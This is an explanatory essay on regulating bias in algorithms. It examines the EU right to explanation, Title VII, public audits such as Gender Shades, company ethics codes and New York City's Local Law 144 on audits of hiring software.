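The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The preamble gives the example of online recruiting without any human involvement. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a statute authorizes it or the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and contest the result.

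The preamble also says that people should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision. But a preamble is not binding, and the binding articles entitle people only to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Scholars therefore disagreed about whether a right to an explanation existed. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman said in 2016 that it did. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the next year that companies had to describe only how their system worked in general.

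In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely supported the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, in terms an ordinary person could follow, and that a mathematical formula would not meet this requirement. The court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

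The legal scholar Lilian Edwards and the technology policy researcher Michael Veale had argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that such a right would probably disappoint the people who relied on it. One of their objections was that the restrictions cover only decisions that a computer makes alone. An employer might therefore escape them by having a manager approve the program's list. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could extend to a score for job applicants.

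Their other objections would apply even if the right had no gaps. A developer can describe the whole model, which tells an individual little about their own case, or describe what mattered in that case, which is more useful but reveals little about how the model treats everyone else. Most people also lack the time, money and expertise to make much use of either explanation. Edwards and Veale compared this with online privacy notices, which people accept without reading. They warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive an explanation instead of a remedy.

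Suppose a hiring program rejects a woman and she asks why. She learns that a fourteen-month gap in her work history lowered her score by twelve points, and that she would have passed without the deduction. The explanation is accurate, but it gives her no sign of discrimination, because a man with the same gap would have lost the same twelve points. She could discover that the program rejects women more often only by seeing the other applicants' results.

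Explanations can still be useful. If one shows that the program misread a date and the gap never existed, she can ask the employer to correct the mistake. A lawyer who saw the twelve-point penalty might also suspect that it falls mainly on mothers and ask for more evidence. But an explanation would usually help only one applicant. *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes the same criticism of rights to notice and appeal, which can correct individual decisions but are poorly suited to systemic faults.

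This is the best reason to look for other ways to regulate, though it counts against explanations to individuals much more than against transparency in general. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* takes nearly the opposite view from Lee's. It uses welfare economics to argue that when private and possibly prejudiced companies build algorithms, the best regulation requires them to disclose the algorithm and otherwise leaves their training methods alone. A regulator who can examine the program and its data can compare how it treats men and women, which a rejected applicant cannot do. Such disclosure avoids most of Edwards and Veale's objections if the regulator has the staff to examine what it receives and is willing to act on it.

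Like Lee, Edwards and Veale looked beyond the right to an explanation. They preferred duties that apply before anyone complains, such as assessing a system's risks in advance, building data protection into its design and having outsiders certify it. They drew these measures from data protection law, but in Lessig's terms several of them work through architecture or the market.

American legislators have also gone beyond transparency. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter surveyed 75 state and federal bills on AI from January 2022 to September 2024, of which 44 were expressly about bias. Some would have banned particular uses of AI. Others would have required notice, appeals or human review, or restricted the data that a system could use. But the most common approach to bias was to regulate a system's results by making companies test, audit, report or adjust them. So even if Lee was right about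 the scholars of 2022, legislators did not rely mainly on transparency toward individuals.

### One hiring program, four routes

An invented example, not taken from Lee, illustrates the choice of levers. The hiring program described earlier gives points for an unbroken work history and passes 60% of men but only 30% of women. If 500 men and 500 women apply, 300 men and 150 women pass. The government wants to close this gap unless the employer has a good reason for it.

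The United States already has a direct route in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate and covers disparate impact. A rejected woman can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles such complaints, and can later sue. Once she shows the disparity, the employer must justify the points as a business necessity. Even if it does, she can win if it refused a workable alternative, perhaps the same program without those points. But her rejection letter won't include the figures of 300 and 150, and she may have no reason to suspect them.

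A legislature could go further and ban such programs from hiring altogether. A ban would be easy to litigate, since a plaintiff would have to prove only that the employer had used one, but it would return the decision to managers, who may discriminate more. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) cites research showing that implicit biases do some of their greatest damage when people decide without a fixed procedure. A program with sound data and objectives at least removes that source of bias. *Fairness Drift* (2026) cites some evidence for this from lending, where algorithmic lenders have discriminated substantially less than lenders who meet borrowers face to face.

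To use the market, the government might offer a $10,000 tax credit to any employer whose hiring software passes an outside test for bias. Suppose the vendor charges $15,000 more for a version that would pass. The employer would lose $5,000 by switching, so it keeps the old version. It has broken no law, and the rejected woman has nobody to complain to because nobody owed her the better program. Raising the credit to $20,000 would probably work, but taxpayers would then be paying the employer to stop doing something that may already be illegal. A cheaper way to influence buyers is to give them information. New York City, for example, forbids employers to use such software unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year.

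Regulating through norms would rely on shame or professional pride. A public agency could test the most popular hiring programs and name those that reject women at much higher rates than men, or it could train recruiters to ask vendors for these rates. The agency would have to act, but the vendor and the employer could ignore it. A rejected woman could complain to a newspaper or a professional association, though not to a court. Katyal argues for holding companies accountable through broadly similar private measures, including codes of conduct. One difficulty is that vendors already widely promise fairness and accountability without persuading the public, as *Transparency's AI Problem* observes. The paper also observes that people want a say in decisions that affect them.

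Finally, the government could regulate the program's architecture by ordering vendors to stop awarding points for an unbroken work history. As with a limit on nicotine, inspectors would have only a few firms to watch. But a model can often infer information withheld from it. If it still receives each applicant's graduation year and total years of experience, it can detect time away from work. Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie, whom the *Harvard Law Review* chapter cites, make a similar argument about criminal sentencing. They argue that race is so closely correlated with other information that withholding it from the program will not prevent unequal recommendations and may make them worse.

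A rule about results would avoid this problem. The vendor would have to compare pass rates for men and women before each release and correct any gap it could not justify. But the easiest correction may be illegal. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* argues that a planner who cares about equality should still extract every useful signal from the data, however biased, and pursue equality when deciding how to use the predictions. For a hiring program, that could mean a lower cutoff for women, but since 1991 Title VII has expressly forbidden employers to use different cutoffs for men and women on employment tests. The vendor would therefore have to find another way to measure reliability that does not penalize mothers.

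An employer that corrects the results after seeing them also risks being sued by the people the correction hurts. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city threw out the results of its fire department's promotion exam because they showed large racial disparities and it feared a lawsuit. A group of mostly white firefighters sued over that decision, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. Testing a program before anyone applies is therefore safer than discarding its results afterward, which is a reason to regulate the vendor's design process.

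Whether the rejected woman could enforce the design rule herself would depend, as with building codes, on how the legislature wrote it. Even if she could, she might not notice a violation. Tien warns in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* that people may not even perceive regulation of this kind. An applicant who never saw the points for an unbroken history would not know that the vendor had failed to remove them.

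### Where direct regulation ends

A disclosure law is hard to place in this scheme. Suppose a legislature orders the employer to publish its pass rates for men and women and fines it for refusing. The law directly regulates what the employer publishes, so an employer that reports passing 60% of men and 30% of women has fully complied. The law can affect the rates themselves only indirectly, by embarrassing managers, making applicants wary or attracting a lawyer's interest.

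The same is true of the right to an explanation, which Lee associates with direct regulation. A company complies if it gives every rejected applicant a clear and honest explanation, even if its program remains as biased as before. Lessig would call an order to redesign the program indirect, but the right to an explanation may affect bias even less directly.

*Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) defines direct and indirect regulation differently. It calls regulation direct if it imposes a change on the algorithm itself, and indirect if it applies to the company in control or to the surrounding conditions. One example of direct regulation is the European competition case that led Microsoft to produce a version of Windows without its media player. Lessig would count the same case as indirect, because the law changed the software in order to change what people did with it. Whichever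 label applies, hardly anyone bought the new version, because Microsoft could go on selling the old one.

Lessig knew that the distinction was troublesome. In a footnote to *The Law of the Horse*, he compared it with the doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy that treats harm a person intends as worse than harm they merely foresee. He also cited a 1937 Supreme Court case, *National Labor Relations Board v. Jones & Laughlin Steel*. He wrote that the difficulty comes only when someone has to draw the line, and he saw no need to draw it. This was sensible for his purposes, because a government that wants fewer people to smoke can compare a tax with a ban without deciding which label suits each.

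But the 1937 case also shows why people sometimes have to distinguish direct from indirect effects. Jones & Laughlin had fired ten workers who were active in a union, and the labor board ordered the company to take them back. The company argued that making steel affected trade between the states only indirectly, so Congress had no power to protect the workers. The Court had accepted similar arguments shortly before, but this time it ruled for the board. If it had ruled that the effect was only indirect, the workers would have lost their federal claim.

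With biased software, an applicant's claim can likewise depend on exactly what the law orders. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter describes a New Jersey bill that would have let employees contest any adverse decision that resulted from an automated tool and obtain a written statement of the specific reasons. In one way the bill was generous, because most American employees have no such right when a manager makes the decision. But an employee could use the right to reasons only to demand the statement, and would still need Title VII or a similar law to do anything about discrimination that the statement revealed.

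For this purpose, asking what the employer owes and to whom is more useful than sorting laws into direct and indirect. A duty to publish pass rates may be enforceable by the public, by a regulator or, in practice, by nobody. A duty not to discriminate can give the injured person a job or compensation, but Lee's broad category of direct regulation also includes transparency duties that provide neither.

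### Adding a lever or replacing a duty

Lee argues that employers should keep their legal duty not to discriminate, and that the government should add taxes, public tests or design rules because the duty works badly alone. This is easy to confuse with a more radical proposal, in which these measures would replace the duty. The case against transparency supports adding the measures but gives little support for removing the duty. If rejected applicants cannot make much use of an explanation, they need better evidence and more people looking into discrimination on their behalf, but they still need to be able to bring a legal claim.

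Lessig's writing gives some support to both. In *The Law of the Horse* he wrote that regulation is always a mix. But two years earlier, in *The Constitution of Code*, he had said that one constraint could in principle substitute for another, so a rule in software might replace a rule in law. Substitution is often harmless when the aim is to change a total, such as the number of cigarettes smoked in a country. If a tax cuts smoking as much as a ban would, adding the ban achieves little. Discrimination can also be measured as a total, but each victim has a separate grievance. If a subsidy persuades nine employers in ten to buy fairer software, most applicants are better off, but a woman whom the tenth employer rejects has lost as much as before.

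Lawmakers can also use a lever to strengthen the duty. *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* proposes that if an employer fails to audit its hiring software for disparate impact and correct it, courts could treat the failure as initial evidence of intent to discriminate. The employer could rebut that evidence, but it would have to explain itself. An applicant would therefore benefit from an audit rule even if the employer ignored it. The paper also proposes giving applicants access to the file of information about them that the program used, which makes better use of transparency than an explanation alone.

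An audit can also weaken an employer's defense by revealing what its software does. Amazon discovered in 2015 that a program it had built to screen résumés, but had not put to use, was marking down women's applications. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter suggests that if Amazon had used the program, it could hardly have pleaded business necessity once someone there knew about the bias, because adjusting the program was an obvious alternative. If knowing about bias makes a company easier to sue, a cautious company may prefer not to audit its software unless the law requires an audit or penalizes the lack of one.

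A lawsuit can also lead to a check on how software is designed. In *Louis v. SafeRent*, renters in Massachusetts sued a company whose software scored prospective tenants. They said that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic renters and against people who paid with housing vouchers. The company denied wrongdoing but settled, and a court approved the agreement in November 2024. *Fairness Drift* notes that the settlement requires a third party to validate any new screening score before the company uses it. The renters won this requirement by suing over discrimination, and they probably could not have won it by complaining that they had not received an explanation.

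*The Litigation Solution* argues for leaving discrimination by AI to the courts instead of writing design rules. It says that lawmakers cannot define bias objectively in advance or remove it without some loss of accuracy, privacy or innovation, and that trying to do so can protect established companies from competition. It is right about definitions. A legislature that orders equal pass rates has chosen one idea of fairness over others, and that idea may be wrong for some jobs, whereas a judge can hear why a particular employer wants an unbroken work history for a particular job. But judges hear only the cases that people bring. The woman with the fourteen-month gap might never sue because she lacks evidence, and the employer would then have no reason to look at its figures. Even someone who thinks that courts should decide what counts as discrimination therefore has a reason to require testing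 and record-keeping.

Legislators can also turn a mixture of direct and indirect regulation into a substitute for direct regulation without repealing anything. Suppose they require a yearly audit of hiring software and, to encourage employers to cooperate, make any employer that passes immune from disparate impact claims. The auditor tests the program on last year's applicants across the country and finds that it passes men and women at similar rates. This year, at one warehouse, it passes twice as many men as women. The women who applied there can show the disparity, but the employer's audit certificate defeats their claim.

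## Norms: public audits of face recognition and company codes

An audit certificate that defeats legal claims would be valuable to an employer because a statute gave it that power. Without such a statute, companies will test their software for bias only if customers, competitors or their own engineers expect it. Lessig would call this expectation a social norm. A government that wants to rely on such a norm needs to know how a new norm displaces an old one, and what happens when companies prefer the old one.

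### How a better norm spreads

Randal Picker, one of the Chicago scholars whom Eric Posner had named in 1997, used computer simulations to study how norms spread. In *Simple Games in a Complex World*, Picker (1997) put 10,201 simulated players on a 101-by-101 grid whose edges join up, so that every player has eight neighbors. In each round, a player follows one of two norms toward all eight neighbors. For each neighbor who follows the same norm, the player earns 1 point if it is the worse norm and *b* points, where *b* is more than 1, if it is the better one. A mismatch earns nothing. Each player then compares their own score with their neighbors' and in the next round follows the norm of whoever scored highest.

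The outcome depends on *b* and on how many players start with the better norm. When *b* was 1.05 and half the players started with each norm, the grid settled into a patchwork of both. Raising *b* to 1.25 let the better norm take over completely, but not if only 20% of players started with it. With *b* at 1.65, Picker ran the simulation 100 times for each starting share. The better norm won every time if at least 15% of players started with it, about half the time at around 11%, and never at 4% or less.

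Small groups explain this narrow band. Suppose six players in a two-by-three block follow the better norm and everyone around them follows the worse one. The two players in the middle each have five like-minded neighbors, so with *b* at 1.65 they each earn 8.25 points. Nobody who follows the worse norm can earn more than 8, so the outsiders who can see the middle players copy them, and the block grows until it covers the grid. A block of five fails because its most successful member earns only 6.6 points, while some outsiders next to it earn 7. When a random 10% of players started with the better norm, 55 of 100 runs produced no block large enough to grow.

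Picker also varied how far the players could see. In one version, they earned points from only four neighbors, and *b* was 1.15. If they could see only those four, the better norm won every time only when fewer than about 8% of players started with the worse one. Letting them also see their four diagonal neighbors raised that threshold to about 64%. Extra information usually helped, though not always this much, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to change an industry by publishing test results.

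Picker's historical example is the end of footbinding in China, which he takes from the political scientist Gerry Mackie. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second pledge made the first easier to keep, because daughters with natural feet could still find husbands. In the district of Tinghsien, 99% of women had bound feet in 1889 and 94% in 1899, but by 1919 practically none did. Picker concludes that a government, a charity or a business could seed a new norm in the same way at little risk, because a bad norm would die out.

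But he also listed the model's limits, and two of them matter a great deal for biased software. The model assumes that everyone on the grid gains from the better norm and that switching costs nothing. A company has to pay to retrain a face-recognition program, and most of the benefit goes to other people, whose faces the program would otherwise get wrong. For that company *b* may be below 1, in which case a small cluster of companies that adopted the norm would not spread it to the rest. Publicity could raise the payoff if buyers and journalists punished the makers of programs that do badly.

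### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) provided a test of this. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research, part of a company whose product they criticized. They examined gender classification, in which a program labels the face in a photograph male or female. This is an easier task than face recognition, which tries to identify the person. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold gender classification to developers, who could build it into their own products.

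The photo collections that researchers normally used for such tests contained few dark-skinned people. In two prominent collections, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, and in one of them 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A program that mislabeled a third of those women and nobody else would still have been over 98% accurate on that collection.

Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries they chose partly because their parliaments had many women. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the researchers classed the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. They used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and cover a wide range of skin colors.

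In the spring of 2017, the three programs had overall error rates between 6.3% and 12.1%. Microsoft's program mislabeled 20.8% of the darker-skinned women, Face++'s 34.5%, and IBM's 34.7%. Random guessing would have mislabeled 50%. None of the programs mislabeled more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces but at least 61% of each program's mistakes.

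Poor photographs could have caused some of this, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin ranged widely. The pattern held, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. They did not conclude that skin color itself caused the errors. The training data may also have lacked the facial shapes, hairstyles or makeup of the women in the portraits.

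### What publicity changed

The researchers sent their results to the three companies in December 2017, in a draft that did not name the companies, and published the names the following February. Computer security researchers similarly tell a product's maker about a flaw before publishing it, so that the maker has time to fix it. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same portraits in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By August, all three companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after receiving the draft and the others after about 190. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos.

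The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates across four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
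| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

Amazon's program in 2018 performed much like IBM's and Face++'s had the year before. It mislabeled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The companies named in the earlier audit had by then cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points without becoming less accurate for any other group.

This is good evidence that naming a company works, though it did not come from an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. Raji and Buolamwini also did not pick them at random. They chose Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos's founder sympathized with the norm, writing that the problem mattered to him personally as a minority founder, but his program still misclassified more than a fifth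 of darker-skinned women. The three named companies had been competing while the same journalists watched them, and each could see that the others might fix their programs first.

Some of the progress also depended on who measured it. IBM reported that its new program mislabeled only 3.46% of darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence. The pressure to correct this bias also led IBM to seek more varied training data, and it built a collection of faces from Flickr photographs of people who had never agreed to help develop face recognition.

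The companies had improved their software's performance on the task that the audit measured. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement laboratory, published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms, covering most of the industry, on a different task: deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. The algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. Unlike a wrong gender label, a false match can make an innocent person a suspect.

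Publicity had more effect by giving other people evidence to cite. Civil rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Senator Kamala Harris all used *Gender Shades* in letters about police use of face recognition. San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, restricted or banned the technology. During the protests against police racism in June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition business, Amazon stopped selling its product to the police for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to them until Congress passed a law. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely.

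Public audits and company codes offered no remedy to people whom a program had already misidentified. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after a face-recognition search matched his driver's license photograph to a poor image from a store camera. He sued the city, and a 2024 settlement bars its police from arresting anyone based solely on a face-recognition result. Williams needed a legal claim to get that rule, and improving a program's accuracy on an audit's parliamentary portraits would not have given him such a claim.

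### Whether the gaps persist

Nobody can rerun the original test on two of the three products, because IBM has withdrawn its service and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop guessing people's gender from their faces. Recent research has shifted to face matching, where differences between groups remain.

One cause is how a matching program decides. It gives each pair of photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score exceeds a cutoff. If photographs of two different people exceed the same cutoff once in 10,000 comparisons in one group and once in 1,000 in another, the second group has ten times the rate of false matches. This could happen because the program has learned fewer distinctions among faces in the second group. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which is about face matching by general-purpose AI models, describes earlier research in which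 scores differed between groups in this way. Some of that research found especially high error rates for older African women.

Police often work with worse images than an official portrait. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers degraded computer-generated faces, for instance by lowering the resolution or turning the head. False matches tended to be more common for Black people, and Black women in particular, while white men often had the fewest. This gap narrowed as the images got worse. Missed matches, in which the program fails to recognize the right person, were more common for Black and Asian women, and that gap widened as the images got worse. Generated faces let researchers change one thing at a time, though real faces might give somewhat different results.

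*Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026) finds that error rates differ between groups even when a program's overall accuracy is high. Buolamwini and Gebru made the same criticism eight years earlier. So the audit quickly improved particular products, but it did not establish a norm strong enough to close the gaps across the industry.

### Katyal's case for private accountability

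Outsiders can audit only the software they can access. Anyone could pay to use the programs in *Gender Shades*, but most hiring and lending software is harder to access. Sonia Katyal, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, therefore looked for ways to make companies examine themselves. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* she grants that "government intervention would be much more effective", but she wrote during the first Trump administration and saw almost no interest in the subject in Washington.

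Katyal first suggested codes of conduct. The Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society of computer scientists, had published seven principles in 2017. They called for awareness of bias, a way for people to challenge decisions, and records for auditing a system later. The British Computer Society's code requires members not to discriminate by sex, race, age or disability in their work. Katyal thought such principles would have to apply to the banks, hospitals and public agencies that use the software as well as the people who write it.

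She also proposed a "human impact statement", modeled on the studies that environmental law requires before a major project. Before releasing a program, a company would identify the groups it might affect, estimate how the program's mistakes would affect each group, and explain why it chose its design over the alternatives. Someone other than the programmers would be responsible for compliance. The maker of the hiring program that awards points for an unbroken work history would have to write down that those points cut women's pass rate and that it could have left them out.

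Few companies are likely to write that document voluntarily, because a lawyer for a woman they rejected could use it against them. Katyal saw a different danger, that an impact statement can become a formality. Some American states already prepare statements on how a proposed criminal law would affect racial minorities, but legislators can pass the law even when the statement predicts serious harm.

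Because a company's own interests may shape what it writes about itself, Katyal wanted to protect employees who report problems. Companies often treat their algorithms as trade secrets and could sue an engineer who revealed one. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives some protection by allowing an employee to disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law.

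This is the strongest of her three proposals, and the only one that already had a statute behind it. Lessig would call it indirect regulation, since the law makes it safer to enforce a norm from inside a company. But the statute does not protect an engineer who goes to a newspaper or who finds a disparity that is unfair but legal, and it does not help with disputes that involve no trade secret. Gebru later helped lead a Google team on the ethics of AI, and left in December 2020 after a conflict over a paper on the risks of language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

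Katyal's later writing is less hopeful about private norms. *Lex Reformatica* (Katyal, 2022) revisits legal scholar Joel Reidenberg's 1998 argument that technical design could govern the internet much as merchants' customs had governed medieval trade. Drawing on articles by several other scholars, Katyal argues that, over decades of weak regulation, such norms have developed without clear legal limits and have often flourished at the expense of equality, privacy and due process. She is particularly concerned about private compliance systems that satisfy the letter of the law while helping companies get around civil rights.

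Katyal illustrates the old distrust of regulation with Lessig's remark that overregulation "stifles creativity". This is slightly unfair to Lessig, who made the remark in a book about copyright and had never trusted companies to regulate themselves on privacy. Katyal's own view also changed less than it seems. In 2019 she had recommended private measures because the state was doing nothing, and by 2022 she had seen more of the harm caused by its inaction.

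### Do company codes bind anyone?

Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) warned that companies could offer ethics as a replacement for law. Brent Mittelstadt's *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) compared software development with medicine, which also relies on broad principles. Doctors owe duties to their patients and can lose the right to practice for breaking them, while developers mainly owe duties to their employers and have no licensing board to enforce a code of ethics.

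Even a well-meaning developer may take little notice of a code of ethics. In 2018 Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas from software work, and asked some of the participants to consider the Association for Computing Machinery's general code of ethics. The code made no detectable difference to their decisions. Reading a code once is a weak intervention, though few codes come with anything stronger. A company that trained and promoted people by its code might do better.

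The charge that companies use codes to prevent legislation is harder to prove, because it concerns their motives. Microsoft publicly asked for legislation on face recognition and supported the law that Washington State passed in 2020, but a company that welcomes regulation may still prefer a mild version. The Washington law requires companies that sell the technology to public agencies to let outsiders test it for unfair differences between groups, which made the method of *Gender Shades* a legal requirement. The American Civil Liberties Union opposed the law because it wanted a moratorium and thought the law would allow police use to spread.

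Google's revision of its AI principles in February 2025 supports the complaint that codes are unenforceable. The original 2018 principles listed uses the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google removed the list, citing global competition over AI. The promise to avoid unfair bias, which had been one of seven objectives, became part of a sentence about testing and safeguards. Google could make these changes on its own, and nobody who had relied on the old principles could object in court.

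Meta's record shows how much a norm depends on people having time to enforce it. In November 2021, a few days after changing its name from Facebook, the company said it would shut down the system that recognized people in Facebook users' photographs and delete more than a billion face templates. In February 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition to its smart glasses. According to the newspaper, an internal document proposed launching it when the groups most likely to object would be busy with other concerns. An Illinois statute lets people sue a company that collects their face data without consent, so it does not depend on public attention in the same way. Facebook had already settled a lawsuit under that statute for $650 million.

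Defenders of codes can reply that some companies have kept expensive promises. Microsoft was applying an internal standard for responsible AI when it stopped offering to guess gender, a feature it had already repaired. A written standard gives employees something to cite in arguments with the sales department, even if no outsider can enforce it. It can also make legislation more likely, since legislators find it easier to require what some companies already do.

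A company's public promise can acquire legal force, because American companies may not deceive their customers and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that do. In December 2024 the commission accused IntelliVision, which sells face-recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. IntelliVision had also said that it trained the software on millions of faces, but the commission said it had used images of about 100,000 people. The company agreed to stop making such claims unless it had competent testing to support them.

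This fits Richard Epstein's view that social sanctions supplement legal coercion, since customers' dislike of bias gave IntelliVision a reason to claim its software was unbiased, and the law gave it a reason not to lie. But a company can avoid this kind of liability by promising less. The order let IntelliVision sell biased software as long as it did not call the software unbiased, and gave no legal claim to the people whose faces the software gets wrong.

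## Markets: New York City's published audits of hiring software

A company that makes no claims about bias in its software cannot be accused of breaking a promise, so New York City tried to prevent such silence about hiring software. Since July 2023, employers that use software to screen people for jobs in the city have had to publish figures on how often it selects men, women and members of different racial groups. The city does not tell employers what the figures should be. It expects applicants, employers and software vendors to react to them, so the law tries to reduce bias through the market.

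### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city. Such a tool uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. The law does not cover spam filters or ordinary spreadsheets. It also does not cover programs that search a database for people to invite to apply, because it protects only people who have applied for a particular position. Companies that make and sell the software have no duties under the law.

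The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined "substantially assist or replace" in a 2023 rule. An employer falls under the law if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence, including a manager's opinion. For example, the law applies if a score counts for half of a decision and an interview and references count for a quarter each. If each counts for a third, the law does not apply unless the score can overrule the other two.

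An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped develop, sell or use the tool, and cannot have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, though one of them normally pays for the audit. The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The law does not require testing for bias by age or disability.

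The employer must then post a summary on the jobs section of its website, with the number of applicants in each group, their results and the source of the data. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also notify applicants who live in the city of the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the website is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

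A first violation costs up to $500, and later ones cost between $500 and $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. Only the city can collect these penalties. Rejected applicants cannot sue under Local Law 144, but they keep any rights they have under other laws.

### Working out the impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 200 women and 200 men apply and the software selects 30 women and 50 men, the rates are 15% and 25%. The women's impact ratio is 15 divided by 25, or 0.60. The men's is 1.00 because their selection rate is the highest.

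Employment lawyers would compare the 0.60 with the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Four-fifths of 25% is 20%, so the software would have needed to select 40 women to reach the threshold.

The four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb. An employer with a ratio of 0.60 can still win a lawsuit by showing that its selection method is necessary for the job, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85 can lose if so many people applied that chance could not explain the gap. In the example, if the software treated men and women alike, a gap as large as the one between 15% and 25% would arise by chance only about once in 80 times. With only 20 applicants of each sex, selecting 3 women and 5 men would also give a ratio of 0.60,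 but the gap could easily be due to chance.

Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.60 and the numbers behind it. The employer may then keep using the software without explaining the gap, reducing it or reconsidering the 170 women who failed, and it has no further obligation to the city until the next annual audit. In one of the city's own examples of a proper audit, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. The rule does not require the employer to do anything about that disparity.

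Many tools score applicants without selecting any of them. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, then divides it by the share for the highest-scoring group to get the impact ratio. This method can hide a large disparity. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, it has selected 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

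### How publicity is supposed to reduce bias

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory behind the law. Applicants who read the audits can avoid employers with poor results. Employers will want to keep those applicants and stay out of trouble with federal regulators, so they will look for fairer software, which gives vendors a reason to build it. The law also creates paying work for auditors, who might get better at detecting bias with practice.

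Publicity may work this way, since several makers of face-analysis software improved their products after researchers published the products' error rates. But those researchers tested competing products on the same photographs and put the results side by side. New York's employers each publish their own audit on their own website, using different data. Someone buying hiring software would have to find the audits and then work out whether differences in the results came from the programs or the applicants.

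Employers, not applicants, are the customers in this market. A woman can refuse to apply to companies with poor audit results, but few people looking for work can be so selective. She also has no way to tell whether companies that rely on human recruiters are better. Wright and colleagues point out that employers do not have to publish figures about their human recruiters, who may be more biased than the software.

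The bias may not cost the employer anything either. In the example, the employer wanted 80 people to interview and got 50 men and 30 women. If an unbiased program would have chosen 40 of each, the bias harmed ten women, who lost their places to ten men. But if those men are just as capable, the employer has no commercial reason to pay for a better program.

### Does competition punish discrimination?

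The economist Gary Becker gave a more hopeful account of markets in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957). He treated prejudice as a taste that employers pay to indulge. Suppose men and women each produce goods worth $1,100 a week, but because many employers avoid hiring women, men earn $1,000 and women $900. An employer who hires only men makes $100 a week from each worker, while a rival who hires women makes $200 and can use the extra money to cut prices or expand. As such rivals grow, they bid up women's wages and take business from prejudiced employers.

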